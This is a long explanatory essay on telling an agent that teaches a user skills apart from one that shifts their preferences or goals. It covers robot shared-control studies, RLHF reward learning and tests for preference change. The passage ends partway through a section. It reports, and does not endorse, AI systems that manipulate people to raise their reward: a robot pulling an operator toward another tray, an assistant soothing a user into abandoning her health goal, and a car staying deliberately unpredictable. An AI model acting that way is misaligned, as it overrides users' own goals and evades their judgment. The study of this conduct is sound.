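# Teaching a partner skills versus shifting their preferences and goals

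## What an agent can change in the person it works with

An agent that works with the same person many times changes that person. The agent might be the control software of a robot arm, a tutoring program, a chat assistant or a recommender system (software that chooses which items each user sees). It teaches the person when it makes them better at what they already wanted to do, and it shifts their preferences or goals when it makes them want something else. Anyone who builds or judges such an agent needs to tell these apart, which is hard because both can raise the same success rate.

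An operator steers a robot arm with hand gestures to put objects into one of three trays. They want the objects in tray A but keep dropping them short of it because they misjudge how far the arm lags behind their hand. Software that shares control of the arm can help in two ways. It can move the arm so that the lag becomes obvious and the operator learns to allow for it, or it can repeatedly pull the arm toward tray C, which is easier to reach, until the operator wants tray C. Either way, more objects end up in the tray the operator is aiming for. Both parts of the example come from robot experiments that Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues reported in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023).

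### Skills, beliefs, preferences and goals

A skill is what a person can do unaided, in pursuit of whatever goals they have. Parallel parking is a skill, and it is useful wherever the driver is going. Someone whose car parks itself gains no ability they could use in a car without that feature. This definition is a choice, since scientists have not settled on one. Goldy Yadav, in a co-written 2023 article in *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience*, complained that after several decades of work the study of human movement still lacks a clear idea of what a skill is. Still, the operator's problem is an ordinary case of motor learning. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on motor learning, people refine a movement by comparing the outcome they expected with the one they got. The operator does this when they see the arm stop short and push further next time.

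A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that there is beer in the fridge. A preference is a ranking of options by how much the person wants them, such as tea over coffee. A goal is an outcome the person is trying to bring about, such as catching the 8:15 train. Many preferences never become goals. Most couples would prefer sunshine on their wedding day, for example, but few try to bring it about.

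The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the standard distinction between beliefs and desires: a belief is true or false depending on how things are, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied depending on how things turn out. If the operator thinks the arm lags by two centimetres and it lags by six, measuring the lag will reveal the mistake, but no measurement can show that the operator was wrong to want tray A.

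That last claim needs a qualification, because people want some things only as a means to others. These instrumental preferences depend on beliefs about what leads to what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe that fluoride prevents cavities. If they stop believing it, they may well stop caring which toothpaste they buy. A final preference is for something for its own sake, like a fan's wish to see their team win. Someone can want the same thing in both ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

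An operator who switches trays has not necessarily changed goals. They may have wanted tray A only because they thought it had the most room. If tray C has more, telling them so changes which tray they choose, but their goal is still to find somewhere the objects fit. Suppose instead that a colleague is waiting for the objects to be put in tray A. Then tray C is no substitute, and an agent that gets the operator to prefer it has turned them away from their original goal. The rest of the example assumes this second situation.

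*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), an early call for a science of how AI alters what people want, defines preference more broadly, as any mental process that brings about liking or disliking. The definition is meant to unite several disciplines, and it includes habits, emotions and even beliefs about consequences. It is too broad for judging an agent, because correcting the operator's mistake about which tray has room would count as changing their preferences. We could then no longer distinguish between informing someone and changing what they care about.

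### Reward, horizon and working together repeatedly

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes. It can represent what a person wants or what designers train an agent to maximize, and the two may differ. An agent optimizes a reward function when it picks the available course of action with the highest expected total score. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train such agents, the agent tries actions, receives scores and adjusts its policy (its rule for what to do in which situation) toward whatever scored well. It can therefore learn to influence people if doing so scores well, even if nobody programmed in an intention to influence them.

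The horizon is how many future steps the total includes. With a horizon of $H$ steps, the agent maximizes the expected value of

$$r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{H-1}$$

where $r_t$ is the score at step $t$. Designers often discount as well, multiplying the score $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later scores count for less. The entry on reinforcement learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a diner who tries several bad restaurants before discovering a great, inexpensive one two blocks away. If only tonight's dinner counts, that diner should have gone to the convenient place next door. The bad meals pay off only over a longer horizon.

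Changing a person can benefit the agent in the same way. Suppose the agent earns one point for each object that lands in the tray the operator is aiming for, with ten objects to a session. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Left alone, the operator succeeds with five. Teaching loses points at first because the agent has to let the operator make mistakes and see them. Pulling the arm toward tray C also loses points at first because the operator pulls back.

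| What the agent does | First session | Each later session | Total, 1 session | Total, 2 sessions | Total, 10 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the operator alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Teaches the operator about the lag | 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 83 |
| Gets the operator to want tray C | 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 84 |

An agent that plans for only one session leaves the operator as they are. When it plans for two or more, changing the operator is worth the initial loss. Over ten sessions, teaching the operator and shifting their goals each score more than thirty points higher than leaving them alone. Goal-shifting scores one point higher than teaching, but a slightly easier first lesson would have put teaching ahead. The score counts only how many objects landed, so it doesn't distinguish a change in the operator's skills from a change in their goals.

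In a single encounter, an agent mostly affects what its partner does. When the two meet again, it also affects who turns up. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write this down compactly. In simplified notation, with a prime marking a value at the next step, their model is:

$$(x', \theta', b') \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, \theta, b, a, m)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ the person's preferences, $b$ their beliefs, $a$ the agent's action and $m$ the way the interaction presents things to the person. All three quantities on the left depend on everything on the right, so one action can move the arm, correct a belief and alter a preference at once. Roboticists use the term "internal model" for the quantities in a person's head, such as $\theta$ and $b$, that an agent represents and can influence.

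Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs and preferences separately, which many models do not, but they have no symbol for skill. The operator's knowledge of the lag fits into $b$, but no symbol obviously covers the steadiness of their hand. Kanwal and Tran also separate $a$, which the agent's policy determines, from $m$, which designers and institutions choose. If the camera happens to point at tray C, the operator may drift toward that tray even if the policy did nothing.

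### Why a changed goal is different

Teaching a skill helps a person meet the goals they already had, while changing a goal also changes the standard by which anyone would judge the help. Over ten sessions, the agent that taught put 83 objects in tray A, while the agent that shifted the goal earned 84 points with at most three objects in tray A. By the operator's original goal, the result is 83 against at most 3. By the new goal, the second agent did very well, and the operator would probably report being satisfied in a survey on the last day.

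*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with more at stake. Alice has health problems, and she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any unhealthy orders she makes later. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits. So the assistant soothes her and supports her eating fast food. Alice ends up content and approves of what happened, though the outcome would have horrified her when she made the request. We can't say whether the assistant satisfied her preferences without choosing between her earlier and later ones, and the assistant helped produce the later ones.

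This is why Kanwal and Tran, who build on that earlier work, argue that alignment, the project of making AI systems act as people want, needs a definition that goes beyond satisfying expressed preferences. Satisfying preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects a person's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a related risk "preference laundering". Over a long interaction, a system's own objectives can become part of what its users want, and serving the users then looks just like serving the system. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it shows only that this could happen unnoticed, and measurement is needed to find out how often it does.

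### Welcome changes of taste, and skills that serve someone else

Shifting a person's preferences is not always bad. People pay for courses that change which wines they like, and smokers who want to quit would often be glad to stop wanting cigarettes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that taste refinement and self-restraint hardly make sense unless preferences change, and that people can plan for such change by arranging their surroundings to curb an appetite. Kanwal and Tran add that some institutions shape preferences openly and with wide acceptance. Their examples include moral education, which Aristotle thought should train desire through habit, and public health programmes against smoking.

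They also say that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. The claim that it is unavoidable can mislead. An agent that shares control of the arm will have some effect on the operator, but that doesn't mean it must move them to tray C. A designer who says that this shift was unavoidable should have to show that no other design would have worked.

The evidence on persuasion is also mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a range of laboratory studies have found that talking with AI systems measurably changes people's beliefs, and much of the influence of AI-generated content is benign or even beneficial. The report uses "manipulation" only for changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. The laboratory findings concern beliefs, though, and a person can change their mind about a fact, and act differently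 as a result, without changing their final preferences.

Teaching a skill can serve someone other than the learner. A casino that offers free blackjack lessons teaches a real skill and expects to profit from it. A warehouse may train the arm's operator well and then raise the quota, so the operator works harder for the same pay.

Making an activity easier or harder for a person can also change how much they like it. Franklin and colleagues note that people on average prefer activities that are easier for them, so an operator who masters the arm may come to like arm work and choose more of it. Most people would call that a normal result of learning. An agent could use the same tendency to change the operator's goal without persuasion, by making the arm a little sluggish whenever the operator heads for tray A. The operator would find tray A tiresome, gradually shift to tray C, and quite possibly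 describe the change as their own idea. Behavioural scientists call this added difficulty friction, and they use the word sludge for influence that serves the influencer at the target's expense.

### What a judge has to ask

Someone judging whether an agent's influence was acceptable has to work through five questions, because knowing that the agent taught a person something or changed what they want doesn't settle it. The order matters because each question is hard to answer without the ones before it.

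1. What changed? It may be a skill, a belief, a preference or a goal, and often it is several at once. The comparison has to be with a baseline, meaning the course the person's skills or preferences would have taken without the agent. After enough dropped objects, the operator might have given up on tray A anyway.
2. By how much? A slight lean toward tray C on tired afternoons is a different matter from never using tray A again. Skill and preference also need separate yardsticks, since objects landed per session mixes them together.
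3. Can the person undo it? The new preference may fade once the agent stops pulling. If it does not, the operator may still be able to go back to tray A when they choose, or they may find that they no longer can.
4. Does the person endorse it? They might approve beforehand, afterwards, or on learning how the change came about, and these answers can conflict. Kanwal and Tran propose judging a course of events from the preferences a person has at the end of it. An operator who has come round to tray C would pass that test, and so would Alice.
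5. What did the designers reward the agent for? The other four questions concern one person's history. This one bears on what the agent will do to the next operator. A point for each object in whichever tray the operator is aiming for pays for teaching and for goal-shifting alike. A point for each object in the tray the operator named on the first morning removes that payment for moving them to tray C, but it also gives the agent no credit for helping an operator who has changed their mind for good reasons of their own.

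## How one planning method both teaches a skill and moves a goal

In the tray example, Tian and colleagues used a single algorithm to produce both kinds of influence. Their controller plans over changes in the operator's understanding and goals the same way it plans over the arm's position. Depending on its reward function, it either teaches the operator how the arm behaves or shifts the operator's goal to a different tray.

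### The operator as part of the system

Robot controllers usually plan with a model of the physical world, which predicts where the arm will be a moment after a given command. Tian and colleagues added the operator to that model. In their notation $x$ is the physical state, $u_H$ the operator's command, $u_R$ the robot's command and $\theta_H$ the operator's internal model, for example their estimate of how far the arm lags. (Kanwal and Tran used $\theta$ for preferences alone. Here it can stand for a belief as well.)

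The operator picks commands noisily but sensibly, so that better commands are more likely:

$$P(u_H \mid x;\theta_H)=\frac{e^{Q_H(x,u_H;\theta_H)}}{\int e^{Q_H(x,\tilde u;\theta_H)}\,d\tilde u}$$

$Q_H$ is the total reward the operator expects, given their own preferences and beliefs, if they issue command $u_H$ now and then act as well as they can. The integral adds up the same exponential over every possible command $\tilde u$, so the probabilities sum to one. If a push toward tray A is worth one unit more to the operator than a push toward tray C, it is about 2.7 times as likely.

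The formula assumes that the operator responds to where the arm is without reasoning about why it went there. Tian and colleagues think this assumption suits people who are working alone or who don't realise that the robot is guiding them.

Experience then changes the internal model:

$$\theta_H^{t+1}=f_L(\theta_H^0,\;x^{0:t+1},\;u_H^{0:t})$$

The function $f_L$ takes the operator's initial model, everything they have seen up to time $t+1$ and everything they have done up to time $t$, and returns their updated model. The robot has no direct access to $\theta_H$ and can influence it only by moving the arm, which changes what the operator sees.

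Psychologists have proposed many candidates for $f_L$, and Tian and colleagues chose to learn it from data instead of picking one. They took recordings of someone getting used to an arm and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to output whatever sequence of internal models made the recorded commands most probable:

$$\max_{\phi,\;\theta_H^0}\;\sum_{\text{recordings}}\;\sum_{t}\log P(u_H^t \mid x^t;\theta_H^t)$$

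Here $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. Recordings don't contain the internal model, so the network has to infer it from behaviour. If someone stops six centimetres short on the first try and two centimetres short on the fifth, the fit attributes the difference to a better estimate of the lag, but only because the designers decided beforehand that $\theta_H$ represents the lag. If they had chosen it to represent the goal, the same procedure could have explained the same recording as a change in the goal.

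### One variable, three meanings

Fitting this model exactly would take far too long, because every change in $\theta_H$ gives the operator a new policy that the computer has to work out from scratch. Tian and colleagues therefore assumed simple physics and a simple reward for the operator:

$$x^{t+1}=Ax^t+Bu_H^t,\qquad r_H=-(x-g)^\top Q\,(x-g)-u_H^\top R\,u_H$$

$A$ and $B$ describe how the arm moves, and $g$ is the position the operator is aiming for. $Q$ sets how much they mind being off target in each direction, and $R$ how much they mind effort. A standard result in control theory gives the operator's best command without a search. For instance, an operator who barely minds effort and thinks each push moves the arm twice as far as it does will push about half as hard as they should, and the arm will stop short.

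The internal model $\theta_H$ can stand for any of these quantities.

| What $\theta_H$ stands for | Symbols | Example | Numbers the network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's physics | $B$ and a constant lag $w$ | The operator underestimates the lag | 4 |
| How the person likes to move | $Q$ and $R$ | Reaching straight for a cup or coming down on it from above | 3 |
| The goal | $g$ | Which of three trays to use | 2 |

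From one row to the next, only the last layer of the network changes size. The planner stays the same too. It treats the physical state and the internal model as one combined state, $s=(x,\theta_H)$, and looks for the robot policy $\pi_R$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi_R^*=\arg\max_{\pi_R}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r_R(s^t,u_R^t,u_H^t;\theta^*)\right]$$

The designers treat $\theta^*$ as the correct value. To find the policy, Tian and colleagues trained the robot by reinforcement learning on simulated operators who learned according to the fitted $f_L$. The procedure is the same whether or not $\theta_H$ is something a person can be wrong about.

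### Two reward functions

In every experiment the arm carried out an even mix of the two commands, $u=\tfrac12 u_R+\tfrac12 u_H$. To teach physics, the designers used this reward:

$$r_R=-\|\theta_H-\theta^*\|^2-\|u-u_H\|^2$$

The first term penalizes the gap between how the operator thinks the arm behaves and its real physics, which engineers can measure. The second penalizes intervention, meaning the gap between what the operator commanded and what the arm did. The method's stated purpose is to influence the operator.

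For the trays, the reward was different:

$$r_R=-(x-\theta^*)^\top Q\,(x-\theta^*)-u^\top R\,u-\|u-u_H\|^2$$

Now $\theta^*$ is the position of one tray, and the three terms penalize the arm's distance from that tray, effort, and intervention. (The version for motion preferences scores the arm's movement by a "correct" $Q^*$ and $R^*$ in the same way.) The operator's internal model $\theta_H$ does not appear in the reward function, so there is no term for changing the operator's mind, but the robot still learned to change it.

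An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the operator pushes one unit toward tray A at every step, but the designers have marked tray C as correct. The robot can go along with the operator, which incurs a penalty of 3 per step for heading to the wrong tray. Or it can push hard enough that the arm moves one unit toward tray C. The arm's motion is then two units away from the operator's command, which incurs a penalty of $2^2=4$ per step. Over twenty steps, the penalty is 60 for going along and 80 for overriding, so a planner that assumes the operator's goal is fixed will go along. But if five steps of overriding are enough to change the operator's goal to tray C, the other fifteen incur no penalty and the total is only 20. A planner that accounts for the operator's learning will therefore override them.

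All this depends on $\theta^*$ being right, and Tian and colleagues state this assumption openly: "we assume that the robot knows best". The assumption is reasonable in their simulation, where only one tray has enough room and the robot's sensors detect this but the operator hasn't noticed. It is also reasonable in the cup task, where a straight reach tends to end in a failed grasp and coming down from above usually works. However, the planner cannot check whether the designers had a good reason for treating a particular tray as correct. If a colleague is waiting for the objects at tray A and someone has entered tray C as $\theta^*$, the robot will steer the operator toward tray C just as strongly.

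Tian and colleagues simulate a person whose reward changes, but they note in a footnote that the reward could instead be fixed while only the subgoals change. For example, an operator may have wanted tray A only because it had room. They also predict that robots will commonly fail to represent this hierarchy of subgoals under a fixed reward. Such a robot would treat someone who picked the wrong tray by mistake exactly like someone who picked it on purpose.

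### What the simulations found

In the physics simulations, simulated people learned to keep a lunar lander upright or to steer an arm with one faulty motor. The teaching robot corrected their internal models about as fast as a robot that had the true learning rule, and much faster than no intervention or random nudges. It also stopped intervening once the person's model was accurate, except in the arm task with simulated people who learned only from large surprises. Their last small errors never went away, and the robot never stopped intervening.

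In the tray and cup simulations, the robot that takes the operator's learning into account when planning intervenes heavily at the start, changes the operator's goal or way of moving, and then has little left to do. A comparison robot that assumes the operator doesn't change pushes too weakly to have any effect. After the two work against each other for a while, the robot "gives up", as Tian and colleagues put it, and carries out the operator's commands. It defers only because its model doesn't allow for the operator's goal to change, and it scores worse than the robot that changes that goal.

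These results depend heavily on how the simulated operators learn what they want. One kind applied Bayes' rule to their own goal:

$$b^{t+1}(\theta_H)\;\propto\;P(u^t \mid x^t,\theta_H)\;b^t(\theta_H)$$

Here $b^t$ is the probability the operator assigns to each tray being their goal, and $u^t$ is the movement the arm actually made, half of which came from the robot. Such an operator infers what they want from where the arm goes. Suppose they start with 80% on tray A and 10% on each of the others, and each movement toward tray C is four times as likely if tray C is the goal. After two such movements, they have 64% on tray C and 32% on tray A. The other kind of operator adjusted their goal step by step in whatever direction made the arm's movement more probable, which has much the same effect.

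The simulations show that a planner will exploit operators whose goals follow the arm, but not that people's goals behave this way. Someone with a colleague waiting at tray A would more likely conclude that the arm was broken than change their goal.

### The test on real people

Tian and colleagues tested only the teaching of physics with real people. The robot in their study did not plan to change any participant's goal or way of moving.

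Participants steered a seven-jointed Jaco arm by pointing a finger at a webcam, and had to move it to four points on a table in a diamond pattern. Software simulated two "new" robots by giving the arm a constant drift, sideways for one and forwards or backwards for the other. Twelve people first learned to use the arm without help, and the researchers fitted the model of human learning to their recordings. Ten other people then made three attempts of about a minute with each drifting robot. One robot taught them and the other did not, and the order varied.

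The teaching robot first exaggerated the drift to make it obvious, then reduced the exaggeration. The researchers could not observe people's internal models, so they measured how far each person's commands were from the best possible ones. Commands were closer to the best when the robot taught, and the difference was statistically significant (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). If teaching had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about one in a thousand such studies.

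That is good evidence that teaching helped, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis that people learned faster. If they did, the gap should widen between the first and second half of a session, but that result missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.098). The arm was also still mixing in its own commands during the measurements, so the study doesn't show what participants could do unaided. All ten participants had technical backgrounds.

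On questionnaires, participants reported neither better performance (p = 0.689) nor a better understanding of the arm (p = 0.299) with the robot that taught. Tian and colleagues suspect the attempts were too short for people to feel the difference. The robot changed how people acted in ways they couldn't report, so asking people whether an agent has influenced them may not reveal much.

The paper also warns that if people have a bias the model leaves out, such as caring only about the next few seconds, the network will adjust its estimate of $\theta_H$ during fitting to compensate. The robot would then be planning over an internal model that nobody has, and could influence people in unintended ways.

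### Agents that aim only at skill

A designer who wants to teach and nothing else can leave goals out of the model. Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022), in *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*, set up teaching as a planning problem in which the hidden state is the student's whole way of doing a task, $\pi_k$ after $k$ rounds of practice. The teacher's reward for the next round is

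$$\sum_{\xi}P(\xi)\left[L(\tau^e_\xi,\tau^{\pi_k}_\xi)-L(\tau^e_\xi,\tau^{\pi_{k+1}}_\xi)\right]$$

where $\xi$ is a practice scenario, $P(\xi)$ is how often it comes up, and $L$ measures the difference between the expert's path $\tau^e$ and the student's. The teacher earns reward when the student moves closer to the expert.

To solve this, they would have needed a model of how students learn, and they judged that no usable one existed for such complex movements. Instead, their algorithm cuts expert demonstrations into short reusable pieces, finds the ones a student fails to use, and builds drills around them. They tested it on people parking a simulated car with a joystick and people writing Balinese characters with a mouse. Practising the pieces improved performance by around 40% compared with practising whole tasks. Personalized drills added up to 25% more, though this was only marginally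 significant (p ≈ 0.06 for writing and 0.09 for parking).

Even this objective doesn't measure only skill, because it also rewards matching the expert's style. Drivers who got personalized drills were about twice as likely to try reversing into the parking space (53% against 27%). The expert also reversed in those situations, so the score counts this as learning. But the algorithm would have rated a driver as unskilled if they could reverse perfectly well but preferred to go in forwards. The paper acknowledges a similar problem, which is that people may write differently because of preference or arthritis, and these differences are hard to tell from noise.

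Work from 2026 comes closer to measuring what people can do alone. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that learner and coach should want different things. The learner wants to do well now, with help. They reward the coach for how well the learner would do if it walked away:

$$r^C=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,r^{\text{task}}_{t+k}\;\middle|\;\text{no assistance from time } t\right]$$

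The coach's original objective takes a lot of computation to evaluate, so they train the coach to raise a simulated learner's skill, measured as a single number between 0 and 1. They prove that, under mild conditions, a coach that makes improvement more likely at every skill level also does better on the original objective.

In the study, 33 people flew a simulated racing drone, with two test laps before and two after about 40 minutes of coaching. Lap times fell by 27.9% with the new coach (p = 0.005). They fell by 11.3% with a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule and by 6.2% with one that intervened as little as possible, but neither of these drops was statistically significant. Direct comparisons between the coaches gave p-values of 0.09 to 0.16, so the new coach's larger drop could still be due to chance. No group practised without a coach, so it is also unclear how much of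 the 27.9% drop came from coaching rather than practice.

In *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues ran racing and parking experiments that included people who practised alone. Their system steers a learner toward situations where help makes a large difference, on the theory that people learn most at the edge of their ability. It therefore needs no explicit model of how a person learns. They criticize the linear physics and quadratic rewards in Tian and colleagues' work as strong assumptions. An earlier system, *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), similarly used shared control to estimate which sub-skills a learner is ready for.

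The two tasks had 60 participants in total. People who practised with this method improved their unaided skill up to seven times as much as people who used ordinary shared control, and they crashed about half as often during practice as people who practised alone. The seven-fold figure comes from parking at an angle nobody had practised. On the racetrack, people who practised alone improved their lap times the most, though they drove less smoothly.

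*CANINE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) coaches people to get through doorways with a robot guide dog. It estimates each of three sub-skills separately (reaching the door, opening it and entering the room) and always has them practise the weakest. In a study of 20 blindfolded people, those it coached opened the door in 11.1 seconds on average, against 14.5 for those who got general instructions. Five of them came back two weeks later and were faster still at opening the door, though slightly slower at the other two sub-skills.

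None of these coaches has a variable for what the learner wants, so none can plan to change it. They could still change it by accident, as the reversing drivers suggest.

### Agents that manage what a partner expects

Other robots plan over a partner's changes without being designed to teach. An earlier example is *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022), in which a robot passed blocks to people who then built a tower, and was rewarded when they built one particular tower. It learned how each person's choice of tower depended on the previous round, and got participants to build the rewarded tower in fewer than 35 rounds. This is closer to shifting real people's goals than anything Tian and colleagues tried on participants, although someone who simply stacks blocks as they arrive can build a different tower without ever having wanted it.

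Nobody can settle that from the robot's model, because it represents the partner as a set of unlabelled numbers, trained only to predict the robot's own reward. Tian and colleagues argue that a robot can't teach someone the correct internal model if its designers never specified what that model contains. For the same reason, an auditor couldn't tell from the numbers what the robot had changed.

Influence of this kind tends to wear off. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that people give way to an aggressive robot in the first few encounters and then adapt. For example, a driver may speed up to block an autonomous car that has cut them off several times. They define influence as robot behaviour that changes a person's strategy and raises the robot's reward, so teaching and goal-shifting both count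 when they raise that reward. Their planner models how people respond to the robot and how those responses change over time. In studies with a drone (11 people) and a driving simulator (20 people), it maintained its influence better than earlier methods across more than 25 encounters.

According to Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, such planners keep their influence by being deliberately unpredictable. Their own robot car, which has to merge in front of a human driver, makes this explicit. It tracks the driver's belief $\phi$ about the car, from 0 (it will assert itself) to 1 (it will yield), and in one mode minimizes

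$$C_{\text{infl}}=w_e\,(1-\mathcal{H}(\phi))^2+w_d\,\phi^2$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\phi)$ is the driver's uncertainty and the weight $w_e$ is four times $w_d$. Tian and colleagues rewarded their robot for making the operator's model accurate. This car scores best when the driver can't tell what it will do.

Thirty people drove against three versions of the car, twenty merges each. They learned that the easy-to-read version would yield, and they increasingly refused to let it in. The unpredictable version kept them back, but their median trust in it was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the readable one. The third version, which switched between the two modes, kept drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one, with a median trust of 3.

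A planner can also use its influence to find out what someone wants. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people toward situations where their next actions will reveal their goals. A robot arm could do this by stopping where the paths to tray A and tray C split and waiting to see which way the operator pushes.

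## Telling a change in skill or belief from a change in preference

An operator who has aimed for tray A for weeks now aims for tray C. They may have got worse at reaching tray A, or only think they have. They may have heard that tray C has more room, or they may no longer care about tray A. Seeing which tray they pick isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but a tester can do so by asking four questions in order.

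| Question | Test | What a yes looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person now do more (or less)? | Switch the agent off, set the goal for them and count successes | The operator's unaided success rate at tray A has changed |
| Do they believe something different? | Ask for a prediction that the facts could prove wrong | They used to expect nine successes in ten at tray A and now expect three |
| Do they rank means differently? | Correct any false belief and let them choose again | They go back to tray A once they have the facts |
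| Do they rank ends differently? | Offer the outcomes themselves, with success guaranteed | They still want the objects in tray C, and not for the sake of anything else |

In the first test, the tester sets the goal, because a skill is useful for whatever goal a person has. If operators chose their own tray, anyone who had switched to the easier tray C would look more skilled. An operator who has lost interest in tray A may also not try hard to reach it, so it helps to pay operators for each success.

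Skill comes first because it affects which beliefs are true. Suppose the agent has done so much of the work that the operator, left alone, now gets only three objects in ten into tray A. If the operator expects to get three in ten, that belief is accurate and doesn't need correcting. The agent has made the operator worse at filling tray A, and switching trays is a sensible response.

The third and fourth questions separate instrumental from final preferences, which logicians call extrinsic and intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* attributes the distinction to Georg Henrik von Wright. Guaranteeing success removes the operator's doubts about reaching the tray, but their preference can still depend on other beliefs. In the entry's example, someone's wish to win a trip to Florida depends on the weather they expect there, although the weather doesn't affect the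 lottery. Similarly, an operator might turn down a guaranteed delivery to tray A because they think the colleague who was waiting there has gone home. The tester therefore has to ask why the operator wants tray C, and keep asking until the operator names something they want for its own sake.

It also helps to ask about options that nobody was trying to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can learn that someone now prefers one brand of mustard to another without learning where a third brand ranks. Suppose the operator used to rank the trays A, B, C. If tray C has become more appealing and nothing else has changed, the new order is C, A, B. If tray A has become less appealing, the new order may be B, C, A. An agent that makes the arm sluggish near tray A would tend to produce B, C, A.

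### Why choices alone do not settle it

Suppose the operator values an object in either tray at 1 and a dropped object at 0. They expect to succeed 90% of the time at tray A and 50% of the time at tray C, so they pick A. Later they pick C. They may now expect to succeed only 30% of the time at tray A, or they may now value an object there at only 0.5. To find out which, a tester truthfully tells them that they succeed at tray A 90% of the time.

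| | Expected value of A | Expected value of C | Choice | Expected value of A after hearing the truth | Choice after hearing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | A | 0.9 | A |
| The belief changed | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.5 | C | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | A |
| The value changed | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.5 | C | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | C |

The test works only if the operator believes what they are told, which the tester can check by asking for a new prediction. It can also miss a drop in how much the operator values tray A. Suppose their expectation of success fell to 0.3 and the value they put on the tray fell to 0.7. Once they learn that the true success rate is 0.9, tray A is worth 0.63 to them. That is still more than tray C's 0.5, so they return to tray A even though they value it 30% less than before. With these numbers, the test detects a drop only if the value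 falls below 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. To detect smaller drops, the tester can make tray C easier until the operator has no preference between the two. An operator who values the trays equally reaches that point when tray C succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 63% for one who values tray A at 0.7.

Watching more choices of the same kind would not have helped. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out the general proof. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability a person gives to a state of the world $s$, and $u_s$ the value they put on outcomes in that state. Take any other set of probabilities $\tilde\mu$ that gives every state some chance, and rescale the values to match:

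$$\tilde u_s=\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s$$

If each probability times its value stays the same, so do all expected values and choices. For example, an operator who gives tray A a probability of 0.3 and a value of 1 makes the same choices as one who gives it a probability of 0.9 and a value of one third.

Economists usually get around this by assuming that money is worth the same to a person however things turn out, and then offering bets. Tsakas shows how that can go wrong. A paralysed man may or may not recover. His wife is indifferent about an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she might value money more if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. If she values it twice as much in that case, her indifference means she thinks his chance is about 82%.

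Tsakas proposes asking about something else, called a proxy. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the real drug. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got, so her bets about the drug reveal what she believes. Say they show that she'd put the chance he had the drug at 60% if he recovers and 20% if he doesn't. Weighted by the chance $p$ she gives to his recovery, these must average to the 50% she was told, so $0.6p+0.2(1-p)=0.5$ and $p=0.75$. This still assumes that she doesn't care about the drug for its own sake, but that is much easier to defend than assuming she doesn't care about her husband's health. Tsakas also considers an existing method, in which researchers give people information and observe how their choices respond. He finds it promising but notes that it may need a lot of data. Telling the operator their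 success rate is a crude version of this method.

So far the operator has chosen what they wanted, given their beliefs, but people also choose badly. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone can't reveal both how rational someone is and what they prefer. An operator who keeps picking tray C might want it, or might want tray A and be bad at acting on that preference. To rule out the second explanation, a tester has to assume something about how people's choices relate to their wants, for example that rested people rarely choose something they don't want.

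### Changing the answers without changing what people want

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. The algorithm has to assume a rule for how people choose based on what they value. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to follow the assumed rule without changing their underlying reward function.

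Participants learned a game in which a van drives across a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, each coin earns one, and driving subtracts a little from the score. They then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. The researchers tried to steer them toward one of two rules for choosing the better path. The score-so-far rule ranks paths by the points already collected. The regret rule ranks them by how little they give up compared with the best possible play. A path that picks up a coin while leading away from the destination can rank high under the first rule and low under the second.

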